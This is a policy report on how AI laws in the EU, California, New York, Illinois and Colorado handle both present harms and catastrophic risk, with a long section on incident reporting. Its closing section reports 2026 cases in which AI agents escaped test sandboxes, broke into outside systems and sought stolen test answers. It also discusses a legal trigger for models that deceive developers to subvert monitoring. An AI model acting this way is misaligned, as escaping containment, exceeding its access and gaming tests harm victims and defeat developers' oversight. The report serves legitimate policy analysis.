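# Which AI policies serve both present harms and catastrophic risk, and which conflict

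## The two agendas and the laws they have produced

AI policy is the set of laws, regulations and public programmes that governments use to try to control how companies build artificial intelligence and how organisations use it. Two groups of researchers and campaigners have shaped much of it. One works on present harms, which are injuries that AI systems already cause, such as discrimination, wrongful denials of credit or benefits, fraud, sexual deepfakes and harm to chatbot users. The other works on catastrophic risk, the chance that AI contributes to mass death or comparable damage, either because someone misuses it or because its makers lose control of it. The groups are usually called AI ethics and AI safety, respectively, and many people belong to both. The two groups often ask legislatures for the same laws but sometimes for conflicting ones.

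A biased hiring tool is a typical concern of the first group. An employer with thousands of applications buys software to rank them. The vendor trained the software on records of past hiring, so it has learned which features of an application went with success. If past employers mostly passed over women, the software will rank candidates lower for features more common in women's applications, even if the data doesn't include anyone's sex. Rejected applicants have no way of knowing that a skewed ranking led to their rejection. On its guidance page *Employment*, the European Commission warns that AI used in recruitment may perpetuate old patterns of discrimination, and gives automated job matching and ranking as an example of a high-risk use.

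The second group worries about cases such as an AI agent escaping its developer's control. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps by running code, sending messages or using online accounts. It might disable its developer's monitoring, copy itself to computers the developer does not run, and keep operating. Nobody could then simply switch it off, and the damage would depend on what the agent was able to do. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists loss of control as a possible catastrophic risk of advanced AI, alongside AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks.

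Relations between the two communities have at times been poor. Critics including the computer scientists Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Deborah Raji have accused safety advocates of drawing attention to speculative dangers and away from people whom algorithms already treat unfairly. This summary of their view comes from *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy*, an article in Transformer by an opponent from the safety community. The article argues that both camps face the same unaccountable technology companies, which lobby against rules of any kind and benefit from the quarrel. For example, Nick Clegg of Meta urged people to look past "speculative future risks" to current problems at a time when Meta had about thirty lobbyists working on AI. The argument applies better to the companies' lobbying than to their products, because the vendor of a screening tool is often not the company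 that trains the largest models, and a law that binds one may not apply to the other.

### Developers, deployers and frontier models

AI laws therefore have to specify whom they bind. A developer builds a model or system, and a deployer uses it on people. The EU's legal term for a developer is "provider". Under *Article 3* of the AI Act, a firm is also a provider if it has someone else build a system and then sells it under its own name. People who use AI for personal purposes are not deployers. In the European Commission's example, a company that develops a CV-screening tool is the provider, and a bank that uses it is the deployer. A third company may also be involved, because the developer may have built the tool on another company's general-purpose model, which can do many different tasks.

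A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so legislators usually rely on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. The usual American threshold is 10^26 operations. SB 53 counts the original training run plus the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (further rounds of training that adjust the model's behaviour), so a company cannot stay under the threshold by splitting its training into stages.

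Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Many companies keep the weights on their own servers and sell access through a website or a programming interface, which lets them watch for abuse and cut off customers. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights instead. Anyone can then download the model, run it and change it, and the developer cannot take it back. A frontier model can also be open-weight, and SB 53 would still apply to it because the law's definition of deploying a model includes making it available for others to modify or copy.

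### Two tracks in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, addresses both agendas through separate sets of rules.

One track concerns how AI is used. An AI system is "high-risk" if its intended purpose falls within one of eight sensitive areas listed in Annex III of the Act. These include employment, education, law enforcement, migration and access to essential services, which covers assessments of a person's creditworthiness. The size of the underlying model makes no difference, so even a small program that filters job applications can be high-risk. AI can also be high-risk as a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a medical device. Developers must show that high-risk systems meet requirements on matters such as data quality and human oversight before selling them, and deployers have duties of their own. The European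 Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* cites an estimate, made while the Act was being prepared, that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements.

The other track covers general-purpose models, whatever people use them for. Their developers must document them and respect copyright law, and the developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic risk". The Commission's examples are help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, large cyberattacks, models that escape human control, and the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs. The legal definition also covers effects short of catastrophe, including negative effects on fundamental rights and on society as a whole, if they arise from the capabilities of the most advanced models and can spread at scale.

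According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has the relevant capabilities once its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. This threshold is a tenth of the American figure, so it covers more models. However, the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and the developer of a model above it can try to persuade the Commission that the model is not among the most advanced.

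One track has fallen behind the other. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* dates the obligations for general-purpose models from 2 August 2025 and their enforcement from a year later. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The rules for hiring, credit and the other Annex III uses were due in August 2026, but European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that would show companies how to comply, and the Commission proposed a delay. The resulting amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The Annex III rules now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products on 2 August 2028.

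So the developer of a frontier model has had European duties for more than a year, while those for the vendor of a CV-screening tool are still a year away. But some of the Act's rules on present harms already apply. Its bans on practices such as social scoring and the untargeted scraping of facial images have been in force since February 2025. The Omnibus added a ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material, and the Commission's timeline gives its start date as 2 December 2026.

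### California's vetoed bill and its successor

American states have mostly passed separate laws for the two agendas. California's first attempt at a catastrophic-risk law was SB 1047, a 2024 bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, at a computing cost of more than $100 million (Emerging Technology Observatory, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*). Fortune (2024) reported that developers would have had to take "reasonable care" to prevent severe harm, such as mass casualties or more than $500 million in property damage, and to build in a way to shut a model down. The bill would also have imposed duties on companies that supply computing power for training, and created a state Board of Frontier Models to oversee the field.

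The Assembly passed SB 1047 by 41 votes to 9, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In the passages of the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) that The Hill quoted, he objected to the bill's scope being based on size. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the expensive ones or more so, and that a law aimed only at the largest could give the public "a false sense of security".

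Newsom then convened a group of experts, which reported in June 2025. On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, he signed Wiener's second bill, SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Despite the veto, it still selects models by size, using the same threshold of 10^26 operations. The larger change was in what developers must do. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), called the new bill "much narrower than its predecessor" because it relies on transparency. A developer must explain how it manages catastrophic risk, but the state prescribes no particular standard. In response to opposition, legislators had also dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

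SB 53 has two tiers. Any company that trains a model above the compute threshold is a "frontier developer" and must publish basic information about each new model and report serious incidents. It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The main additional duty of a large frontier developer is to write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. An earlier version of the bill set the revenue threshold at $100 million. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* estimated that the law covers roughly five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

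The statute's definition of catastrophic risk has become a reference point for other laws. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. (Summaries often shorten this to 50 deaths, which leaves out the injuries.) The incident must also come about in one of three ways:

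- the model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- the model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

The runaway agent fits the third route if the damage is large enough. The hiring tool fits none of the routes, no matter how many applicants it turns away, because unfair rejections are not on the list and they accumulate over thousands of separate decisions.

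### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act started out tougher than California's law and ended up close to it. The legislature passed it in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December on condition that legislators amend it, and she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The original bill, like SB 1047, covered only models that had cost more than $100 million in compute. The final version replaces that test with California's two tiers (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) points to additions to California's framework on incident response, disclosure of ownership, penalties and regulatory oversight. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

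The third state is Illinois, whose General Assembly sent the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) to the governor on 26 June 2026. Only part of the act takes effect on the same day as New York's law. Whistleblower protections and a duty to make disclosures to the state begin in January 2027, while large developers must have a risk framework and undergo audits from 1 January 2028. California had earlier dropped its own audit requirement. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three statutes as substantially harmonised and argues that together they form a national standard in practice, since a company with a frontier model is unlikely to keep it out of all three states.

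### Colorado's law on automated decisions

These frontier laws are the exception among the states. Fisher Phillips, an employment law firm, notes that most state AI laws and proposals deal with bias, discrimination or consumer deception. The best-known example is the Colorado AI Act of 2024, which covered "high-risk" systems in general and required companies to prevent algorithmic discrimination. It never took effect because Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026, about six weeks before the act's start date.

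The new law covers automated technology that materially influences "consequential decisions" about people, and Proskauer confirms that it protects job applicants and employees. It therefore still covers the hiring tool. Companies must provide transparency, documentation and certain rights, but the law no longer requires them to prevent discrimination, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) reports. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. A lawsuit by the AI company xAI that could have delayed that date was pending in May, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

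Federal law could preempt, or displace, all of these state laws. By March 2026 the White House was urging Congress to preempt state AI laws. In September, senators were negotiating a draft bill that would do so, place a duty of care on AI companies, and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Depending on its final wording, such a law could strengthen federal control over frontier models while removing Colorado's protections for job applicants.

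## How to tell whether a measure serves both aims

A law can help one agenda and harm the other, as the Senate's draft bill might, so a list of the harms it mentions is a poor guide to its effects. Some recent scoring tools offer little more than such a list. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, score policies on five attributes, including safety and security as well as civil and human rights. They acknowledge that the scores measure how strongly a text emphasises each goal, not whether the policy would work. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) likewise rates how thoroughly a policy addresses ethical, technical, societal and governance risks. A bill could score well on both tools even if its safety provisions undid its civil rights provisions.

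### Mismatch and value conflict

Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, distinguish two ways an AI rule can go wrong. Vertical misalignment is a poor fit between a rule and the harm it targets, so companies may comply while the harm continues. Horizontal misalignment occurs when a rule advances one value but sets back another. The names come from a table in which each column covers one value, such as privacy or fairness, and runs down from that value to the regulator's objective and then to what companies actually do.

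Their example of vertical misalignment in hiring is the 80% rule. Under this US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission guideline, a selection method is suspect if it picks members of a protected group at less than 80% of the majority group's rate. If a tool accepts half of the men who apply, it should accept at least 40% of the women. Developers often meet the rule by deleting data that correlates with sex or race. If they delete the best predictor of job performance, the tool meets the rule but is less accurate at assessing applicants.

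Their example for catastrophic risk is biological weapons. A limit on large open-weight models may achieve little if attackers can get the same help from small models or closed ones. Guha and colleagues compared published chatbot answers about pandemic viruses with Wikipedia and found similar pointers in both. They suggested that closer checks on laboratories that synthesise DNA might do more good. The chatbots dated from 2023, so the comparison is weak evidence about today's models. But it still makes sense to consider how much a rule would hinder attackers, given what they can get elsewhere.

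Horizontal misalignment can arise within a single agenda. An agency that wants to know whether its software treats racial groups differently needs data on race, but privacy law requires it to collect as little personal data as possible. Of 25 US federal agencies ordered to assess racial disparities, 21 reported data problems. Horizontal misalignment can also arise between the two agendas. People who fear a future catastrophe may demand limits on open-weight models, but outsiders can find bias more easily in a model they can inspect.

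Guha and colleagues find both kinds of misalignment in four common instruments:

- Disclosure requires companies to share information with the public. It can miss its target if nobody can verify the information, and the details may help people to manipulate a system or extract private data from it.
- Registration requires companies to file information with the government. A threshold based on computing power can overlook small but capable models, and the paperwork may favour large companies over small ones.
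- Auditing requires someone to check a system against a standard. The standard may be missing or disputed, and an audit that rewards companies for holding little personal data can make bias harder to detect.
- Licensing requires permission before a company may build or release a system, which can shut out smaller competitors.

Deborah Raji, a critic of the safety community, co-wrote the article, which describes the destruction of humanity as a speculative risk. Its framework doesn't depend on that view. A larger limitation is that the article sets political feasibility aside, so its framework is little help in analyzing bills that fail because legislators spent their time on other bills.

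### Agreement without shared reasons

People can support the same policy while disagreeing about why it matters. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) propose that the two communities do this deliberately, through what constitutional lawyers call an incompletely theorized agreement, in which the parties agree on a practical measure and leave their theoretical dispute open. Stix and Maas cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a precedent.

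They give two conditions. The dispute must look intractable, either because nobody is likely to resolve it soon or because the parties lack the time to work through it. Both sides must also want to address the same urgent practical problem. One of their candidates is norms for publishing AI research that others could misuse. Some people would support these norms out of concern about fraud and the abuse of vulnerable people, and others out of concern about the long-term dangers of developing advanced AI in the open. The other candidates are rules on military AI, disinformation, and technology that shapes what people perceive and believe.

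Stix and Maas support their case with historical examples. Scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s kept to agreed policy goals, which helped them persuade officials and prepare the way for the 1972 treaty limiting those systems. Nanotechnology researchers quarrelled in public in the early 2000s and may have lost influence as a result. These few hand-picked cases show that unity can help, but not how often it does.

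Arnold and Toner (2024), in *AI Regulation’s Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside*, made a similar argument about specific American policies. They expected both camps to support more expertise in government, better ways of measuring AI risks, independent audits, incident tracking, disclosure and clear liability, each for its own reasons. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025), published in Asterisk, is a later example. Its authors disagree about forecasts, with some expecting AI to transform the world within a decade and others expecting gradual change, but they agree on transparency from developers, independent audits and government capacity to track AI.

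Stix and Maas acknowledge that such agreements have weaknesses. The agreements can be brittle, because nobody has worked out how far they extend and a new question may suddenly divide the parties. They are also stopgaps, and settling early on one policy may cut short a discussion that would have led both communities to prefer another. And the proposal assumes that AI policy is urgent, which some people dispute.

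The worst outcome, in their view, is agreement on a principle too vague to guide action, such as requiring developers to ensure "responsible AI development". A March 2026 campaign came close to this. Its demands, according to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026), included criminal liability for technology executives whose products cause serious harm. One supporter may be thinking of a teenager hurt by a chatbot and another of an engineered pandemic. Both can support that wording, but whoever drafts the statute has to decide which harms count.

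Both groups may agree on a precise policy and still be wrong about its effects. The think tank CFG instead judged policies by performance, choosing twenty options for Europe that did well in all five of its AI scenarios. This accounts for uncertainty about the future, but a policy could do well in every scenario and still reduce only one kind of harm.

### What research papers show about the divide

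In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) measured how much the AI ethics and AI safety fields engage with each other's work. They collected 3,555 papers, split almost equally between the two fields. The ethics papers came from the two main AI ethics conferences. The safety papers came from an existing collection, plus papers by 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

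An AI model, GPT-6 Luna, scored each paper from 1 to 4 on two scales. Engagement is how directly a paper addresses the other field's positions, and integration is how far it combines the concerns of both fields. Counting 3 and 4 as high gives four modes:

| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 95.4% of the total |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Low | High | 72 |
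| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 |

The scoring is only moderately reliable. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh rated 272 of the papers themselves, and their initial agreement with the model was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, so the later figures are not an independent check.

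The label "disengagement" also suggests more hostility than the scores support. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe it as a deliberate refusal to engage, but a paper about detecting bias in loan data would fall into this group because it had no reason to discuss runaway AI. Most of the 95.4% may just be specialised papers like this. Open attacks were rare in both fields, at 1.48% of ethics papers and 0.34% of safety papers.

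Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also sorted the papers by topic and found that researchers in both fields worry about transparency, the reproducibility of results and weak governance. But the two groups use these terms with different interests in mind. Ethics papers mostly treat governance as a way to assign liability and hold people to account, while safety papers focus more on keeping systems technically reliable.

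Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found a similar separation in research collaborations. In their author network, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. About 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the fields.

Neither study is about laws. Researchers who never cite each other may support the same bill, and two fields that both value transparency may need different information from a transparency law. A law's effects also depend on its scope, enforcement and the lobbying that shaped it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh explicitly leave out lobbying and funding.

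### Five questions about a design

A better test is to compare what would happen with the measure and without it. The measure serves both aims if it reduces both present harms and catastrophic risk. It creates a conflict between them if it reduces one but worsens the other, and it is independent if it affects only one. Five questions about the measure's design help decide which of these applies.

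1. Which harms trigger the rule? SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, for example, leaves out wrongful rejections. Calling a harm "near-term" or "long-term" doesn't settle the matter. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, point out that these words mix up four things: how advanced the AI is, how far off its effects are, how certain they are and how extreme. Today's algorithms might entrench inequality for decades, for example, which would be a long-term effect of current technology.
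2. Which firms does it cover? A rule for the largest developers may still help job applicants if the vendor of a hiring tool built it on one of the covered models.
3. Who sees the information? A rejected applicant needs to know that software ranked her application. Publishing the full results of a weapons test, by contrast, might help an attacker, so a law may need to send different information to the public and to officials.
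4. What does it cost, and who pays? The costs include staff time in government as well as companies' spending on compliance. Money may not be enough, because skilled people are scarce. Guha and colleagues note that fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs in 2022 went into public service.
5. What does it displace? The same staff, money or legislative time might have gone to another measure. A federal law can also displace state laws directly, through preemption.

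The answers about harms, firms and information identify a measure's direct effects, which are the changes the measure itself causes. The answers about cost and displacement identify its opportunity cost, which is the benefit lost by not using the same resources for another measure. Many complaints about AI safety are about opportunity cost. One is that AI safety distracts from present harms, which Roytburg and Miller call the "distraction argument". This complaint concerns talent and funding as well as attention, and it could be true even if every safety measure had good direct effects. Whether it is true depends on actual budgets and on what people would otherwise have done.

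### An invented example of opportunity cost

Suppose a state agency employs ten auditors to check hiring and lending software, and each prevents 100 wrongful denials a year. The legislature then orders the agency to audit frontier models as well but provides no extra money, so the agency moves four auditors to the new task. These numbers are invented.

The new audits lower the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1% to 0.9%. They also uncover flaws in models that hiring and lending tools rely on, which prevents 150 wrongful denials. Both direct effects are good. But the four auditors have stopped doing work that prevented 400 denials. The net effect on each harm is the direct effect minus the opportunity cost:

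| | Wrongful denials prevented per year | Cut in yearly chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | 150 | 0.1 percentage points |
| Opportunity cost | 400 | 0 |
| Net effect | −250 | 0.1 percentage points |

The measure puts the two aims in conflict, because it lowers catastrophic risk but 250 more people a year suffer wrongful denials. This verdict depends only on whether each harm rises or falls overall, so nobody has to decide how many denials are as bad as a given chance of catastrophe. Legislators would have to decide that if they wanted to pass the law anyway.

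The result changes if the law charges developers a fee that pays for four additional auditors. The original ten then carry on as before, and the measure serves both aims, provided the new recruits would not otherwise have done equally useful work elsewhere. The result can also change without new money, because managers may drop the least useful checks first. If those checks had prevented only 30 denials per auditor, the loss would be 120 and the net effect a gain of 30. The loss therefore depends on the work the agency actually gives up, which may be worth much less than its average work.

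### One instrument, three verdicts

An instrument's name is little help in answering the five questions. Guha and colleagues show that even the boundaries between instruments are "malleable". Registration turns into disclosure if the government publishes what companies file. A duty to disclose test results can work as an audit requirement, and an audit that the government must review before release can work as a licence.

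Registration can also earn any of the three verdicts. The registries below are hypothetical:

| | Registry A | Registry B | Registry C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms | Mass-casualty risks | Mass-casualty risks | Mass-casualty risks and unfair decisions on jobs or credit |
| Firms | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | Anyone who releases a model, including universities and volunteers | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, and vendors of hiring and credit tools |
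| Who sees the information | Security officials | Security officials | The public, except for security details |
| Cost | Low | High for small developers | Moderate, with fees covering the staff |
| What it displaces | Little | Independent research on bias | Little |
| Verdict | Independent | Conflicts | Serves both |

Registry A helps officials trace a dangerous model to its developer but does nothing for job applicants. Registry B lets officials trace more models, but its paperwork leads some academics and volunteers to stop releasing the models that outsiders use to study bias. Guha and colleagues warn of this effect because much public knowledge about large models comes from research and open projects. The number of filings would also be a problem, since one model-sharing website already held more than 120,000 models when they wrote.

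Registry C gives each hiring or credit tool an identifier and records which model it runs on. If three vendors' tools reject the same kinds of applicant, officials can check whether the tools share a model. If a frontier model turns out to have a dangerous flaw, officials can find the registered tools that run on that model.

These verdicts assume that companies comply, but medical research suggests that many would not. American law requires sponsors of clinical trials to record their results in a federal database, and late reporting can bring fines of thousands of dollars a day. Guha and colleagues cite a study in which almost 55% of sampled trials broke the reporting rules, while officials avoided imposing penalties. Enforcement also takes staff, so if a legislature dropped Registry C's fees and assigned the work to inspectors who already check hiring tools, the registry could conflict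 with protecting job applicants, even though companies would file the same forms.

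## Reporting AI incidents

Officials can use a registry to find out which AI systems exist, but they also need to know when one goes wrong. Several new laws therefore require companies to report incidents. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count both harm events and near misses as incidents. A harm event injures people, damages property or the environment, or violates someone's rights. A near miss could have caused such harm but did not, as when a vendor finds that its hiring tool marks down women and fixes it before any employer relies on its rankings.

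People who work on present harms want incident reports to record who was hurt and which company was responsible, while people who work on catastrophic risk want warnings early enough to prevent a catastrophe.

### How a reporting regime works

American data-breach laws already use incident reporting to address an everyday harm, identity theft. When personal data is stolen, the company that held it must report the theft. In many states the report goes to the attorney general, who can follow up with enforcement. Wei and Heim cite Kesari (2023), which found that mandatory reports to attorneys general cut identity-theft complaints by 10.1% on average, possibly because companies took more care.

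How the laws defined a reportable breach mattered. Some states exempted encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole.

Wei and Heim studied nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power, pesticides and healthcare, and identified seven design choices for a reporting system. The table compares California's SB 53 with the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which collects voluntary reports from aviation workers, on each choice. In the fourth row, "hazard" means a flaw in a system, and "situation" means a hazard exposed to the outside world.

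| Design choice | Options | ASRS | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning or accountability | Learning | Evidence about risk, backed by penalties |
| Who reports, and to whom | Companies, workers, users, victims or others; a regulator or another body | Aviation workers, to NASA | Developers and the public, to the state's Office of Emergency Services |
| Type of incident | Safety, security or rights | Safety | Safety and security |
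| How far the risk has materialised | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm event | Any of these | Mostly harm events |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary | Mandatory for developers |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Names removed | Confidential |
| After the report | Sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Feedback to the industry on hazards | Official review and a yearly anonymised summary |

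### Why learning and accountability pull apart

A reporting system built for learning depends on people admitting mistakes that no outsider would have noticed, so it keeps their names confidential and promises not to punish them. An engineer who could lose her job over a report will probably not send it. For accountability, however, investigators need to know who was responsible, and the authorities must be able to impose penalties. Wei and Heim found that systems with both goals are rare in practice, and they suggest building a separate system for each.

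The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) shows how much designers may have to do to win the trust of people who report incidents. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates airlines, so it handed the system over to NASA, which does not. With some exceptions, the FAA cannot use the reports to punish anyone. ASRS has received more than two million reports since 1975.

The model has not transferred well to other industries. American railways set up a similar programme, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined. Wei and Heim doubt that the model would suit AI much better. AI developers compete fiercely and dislike sharing technical details. Their industry also has almost no labour unions, which help run some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes.

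An incident reporting system designed for learning gets most of its material from near misses. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. Another medical estimate is that there are up to 300 near misses for every harmful event. Researchers broadly agree that companies and workers should not be punished for reporting their own near misses.

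Voluntary databases already collect reports of many kinds of AI incidents. The best known are the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC Repository and the AI Vulnerability Database, which take submissions from the public, filter them and publish the results. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that gathers incidents from news reports. These sources help people see what is going wrong, but they often lack the technical information that would explain why. Most of the top contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society rather than the companies that hold that information.

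### What the laws require

SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident". Counsel Stack, a legal research site, carries the statutory definition, which any one of four events satisfies:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, materialises and causes harm;
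- a developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model uses deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The deception trigger is the only one that requires no harm. It does not apply if the model deceived its developer during an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.

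The report can be very short, but it must give the date, a plain description of the event, the reasons it qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model. Developers may amend it later. Large frontier developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Reports are exempt from California's public records law. The office must publish its first anonymised summary of incidents in 2027.

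According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use essentially the same definition but shorten the deadline to 72 hours.

The EU AI Act has two reporting duties, one for each of its tracks. Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk systems, such as hiring tools. Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act defines a "serious incident" by its results:

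- death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

| | SB 53 | EU Article 73 | EU Article 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Frontier developers | Providers of high-risk systems | Providers of models with systemic risk |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 15 days; 10 if someone may have died; 2 for widespread infringements or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Without undue delay |
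| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour cases, an appropriate authority such as the police | National market surveillance authority | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Follow-up | The office reviews the report and may pass it to other officials | The provider investigates; the authority can order a recall or withdrawal | The provider reports possible corrective measures; the Commission can investigate and fine |

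Article 73 covers more of everyday life than any of the American frontier laws. Under the Commission's draft guidance of September 2025, an indirect link between the system and the harm is enough to require a report. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) gives two examples from the guidance: a bank denies a loan because of a flawed AI assessment, and a discriminatory selection tool disadvantages qualified applicants. The law firm expected the final guidance to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed its rules for hiring and credit tools, which probably delays the duty to report their failures as well.

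### The agent incidents of 2026

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models had carried out the attack. The company had been testing their hacking skills internally when they escaped the closed test environment and searched Hugging Face's servers for the test answers.

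According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Hugging Face, the victim, detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to the test. A reporting deadline that runs from the developer's discovery would not have started until OpenAI made that connection.

In two other cases the delay came after discovery. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached the country's Medicare statistics portal, and then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and admitted it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. Google told the public nearly two months later, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

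Anthropic and Meta also disclosed breakouts. In September OpenAI released six more incident reports, covered in CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*. Each company largely decided what to disclose and when. Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met the American definition of a critical safety incident.

California also said that the Hugging Face attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The attack caused no death or injury and far less than $1 billion in damage, so only the law's deception trigger could have applied.

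*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines each element of that trigger. The models bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers, which may count as deception, but they may have used every means available without trying to hide it. The exception for evaluations probably doesn't apply, since OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking in a closed environment, not to provoke an attack on a real company. (KQED reported that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation, but the statutory exception is narrower.) The hardest element to establish is a material increase in catastrophic risk, because a break-in that does limited damage is far less severe than mass casualties.

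Arnold and Llerena mainly object that a developer often has to investigate before it can establish deception or increased risk, while a report is meant to prompt an investigation. The developer also makes the initial judgment about its own model. Carmakers have exploited this kind of vagueness. Wei and Heim note that when American rules were unclear about which documents on safety defects carmakers had to hand over, manufacturers denied that problems were safety-related, and one later recalled cars for those same problems.

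### The EU inquiry

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the EU's AI Office, but the office judged the disclosure insufficient. The Commission then sent requests for information to OpenAI and to Anthropic, whose model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, lists the subjects of the requests as security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models.

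As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings, and a spokesperson said it was still assessing both companies' replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that proceedings could begin in December or be delayed until January. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

The legal basis for a case is uncertain. The attack killed nobody, disrupted no critical infrastructure and did no obvious serious harm to property, so it may not be a "serious incident". Commission guidance includes cybersecurity breaches in the term, but it isn't binding. The Act also exempts research, and both companies' models escaped during tests. Bloomberg's sources suggested treating the escapes instead as failures to assess risk during internal research. That would allow the Commission to act even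 if neither company had broken a reporting rule.

### One attack and one rejected applicant

The next table applies each definition to the attack on Hugging Face and to a biased hiring tool's rejection of a qualified applicant. The SB 53 rows also apply to RAISE and SB 315.

| Definition | Attack on Hugging Face | Rejected applicant |
|---|---|---|
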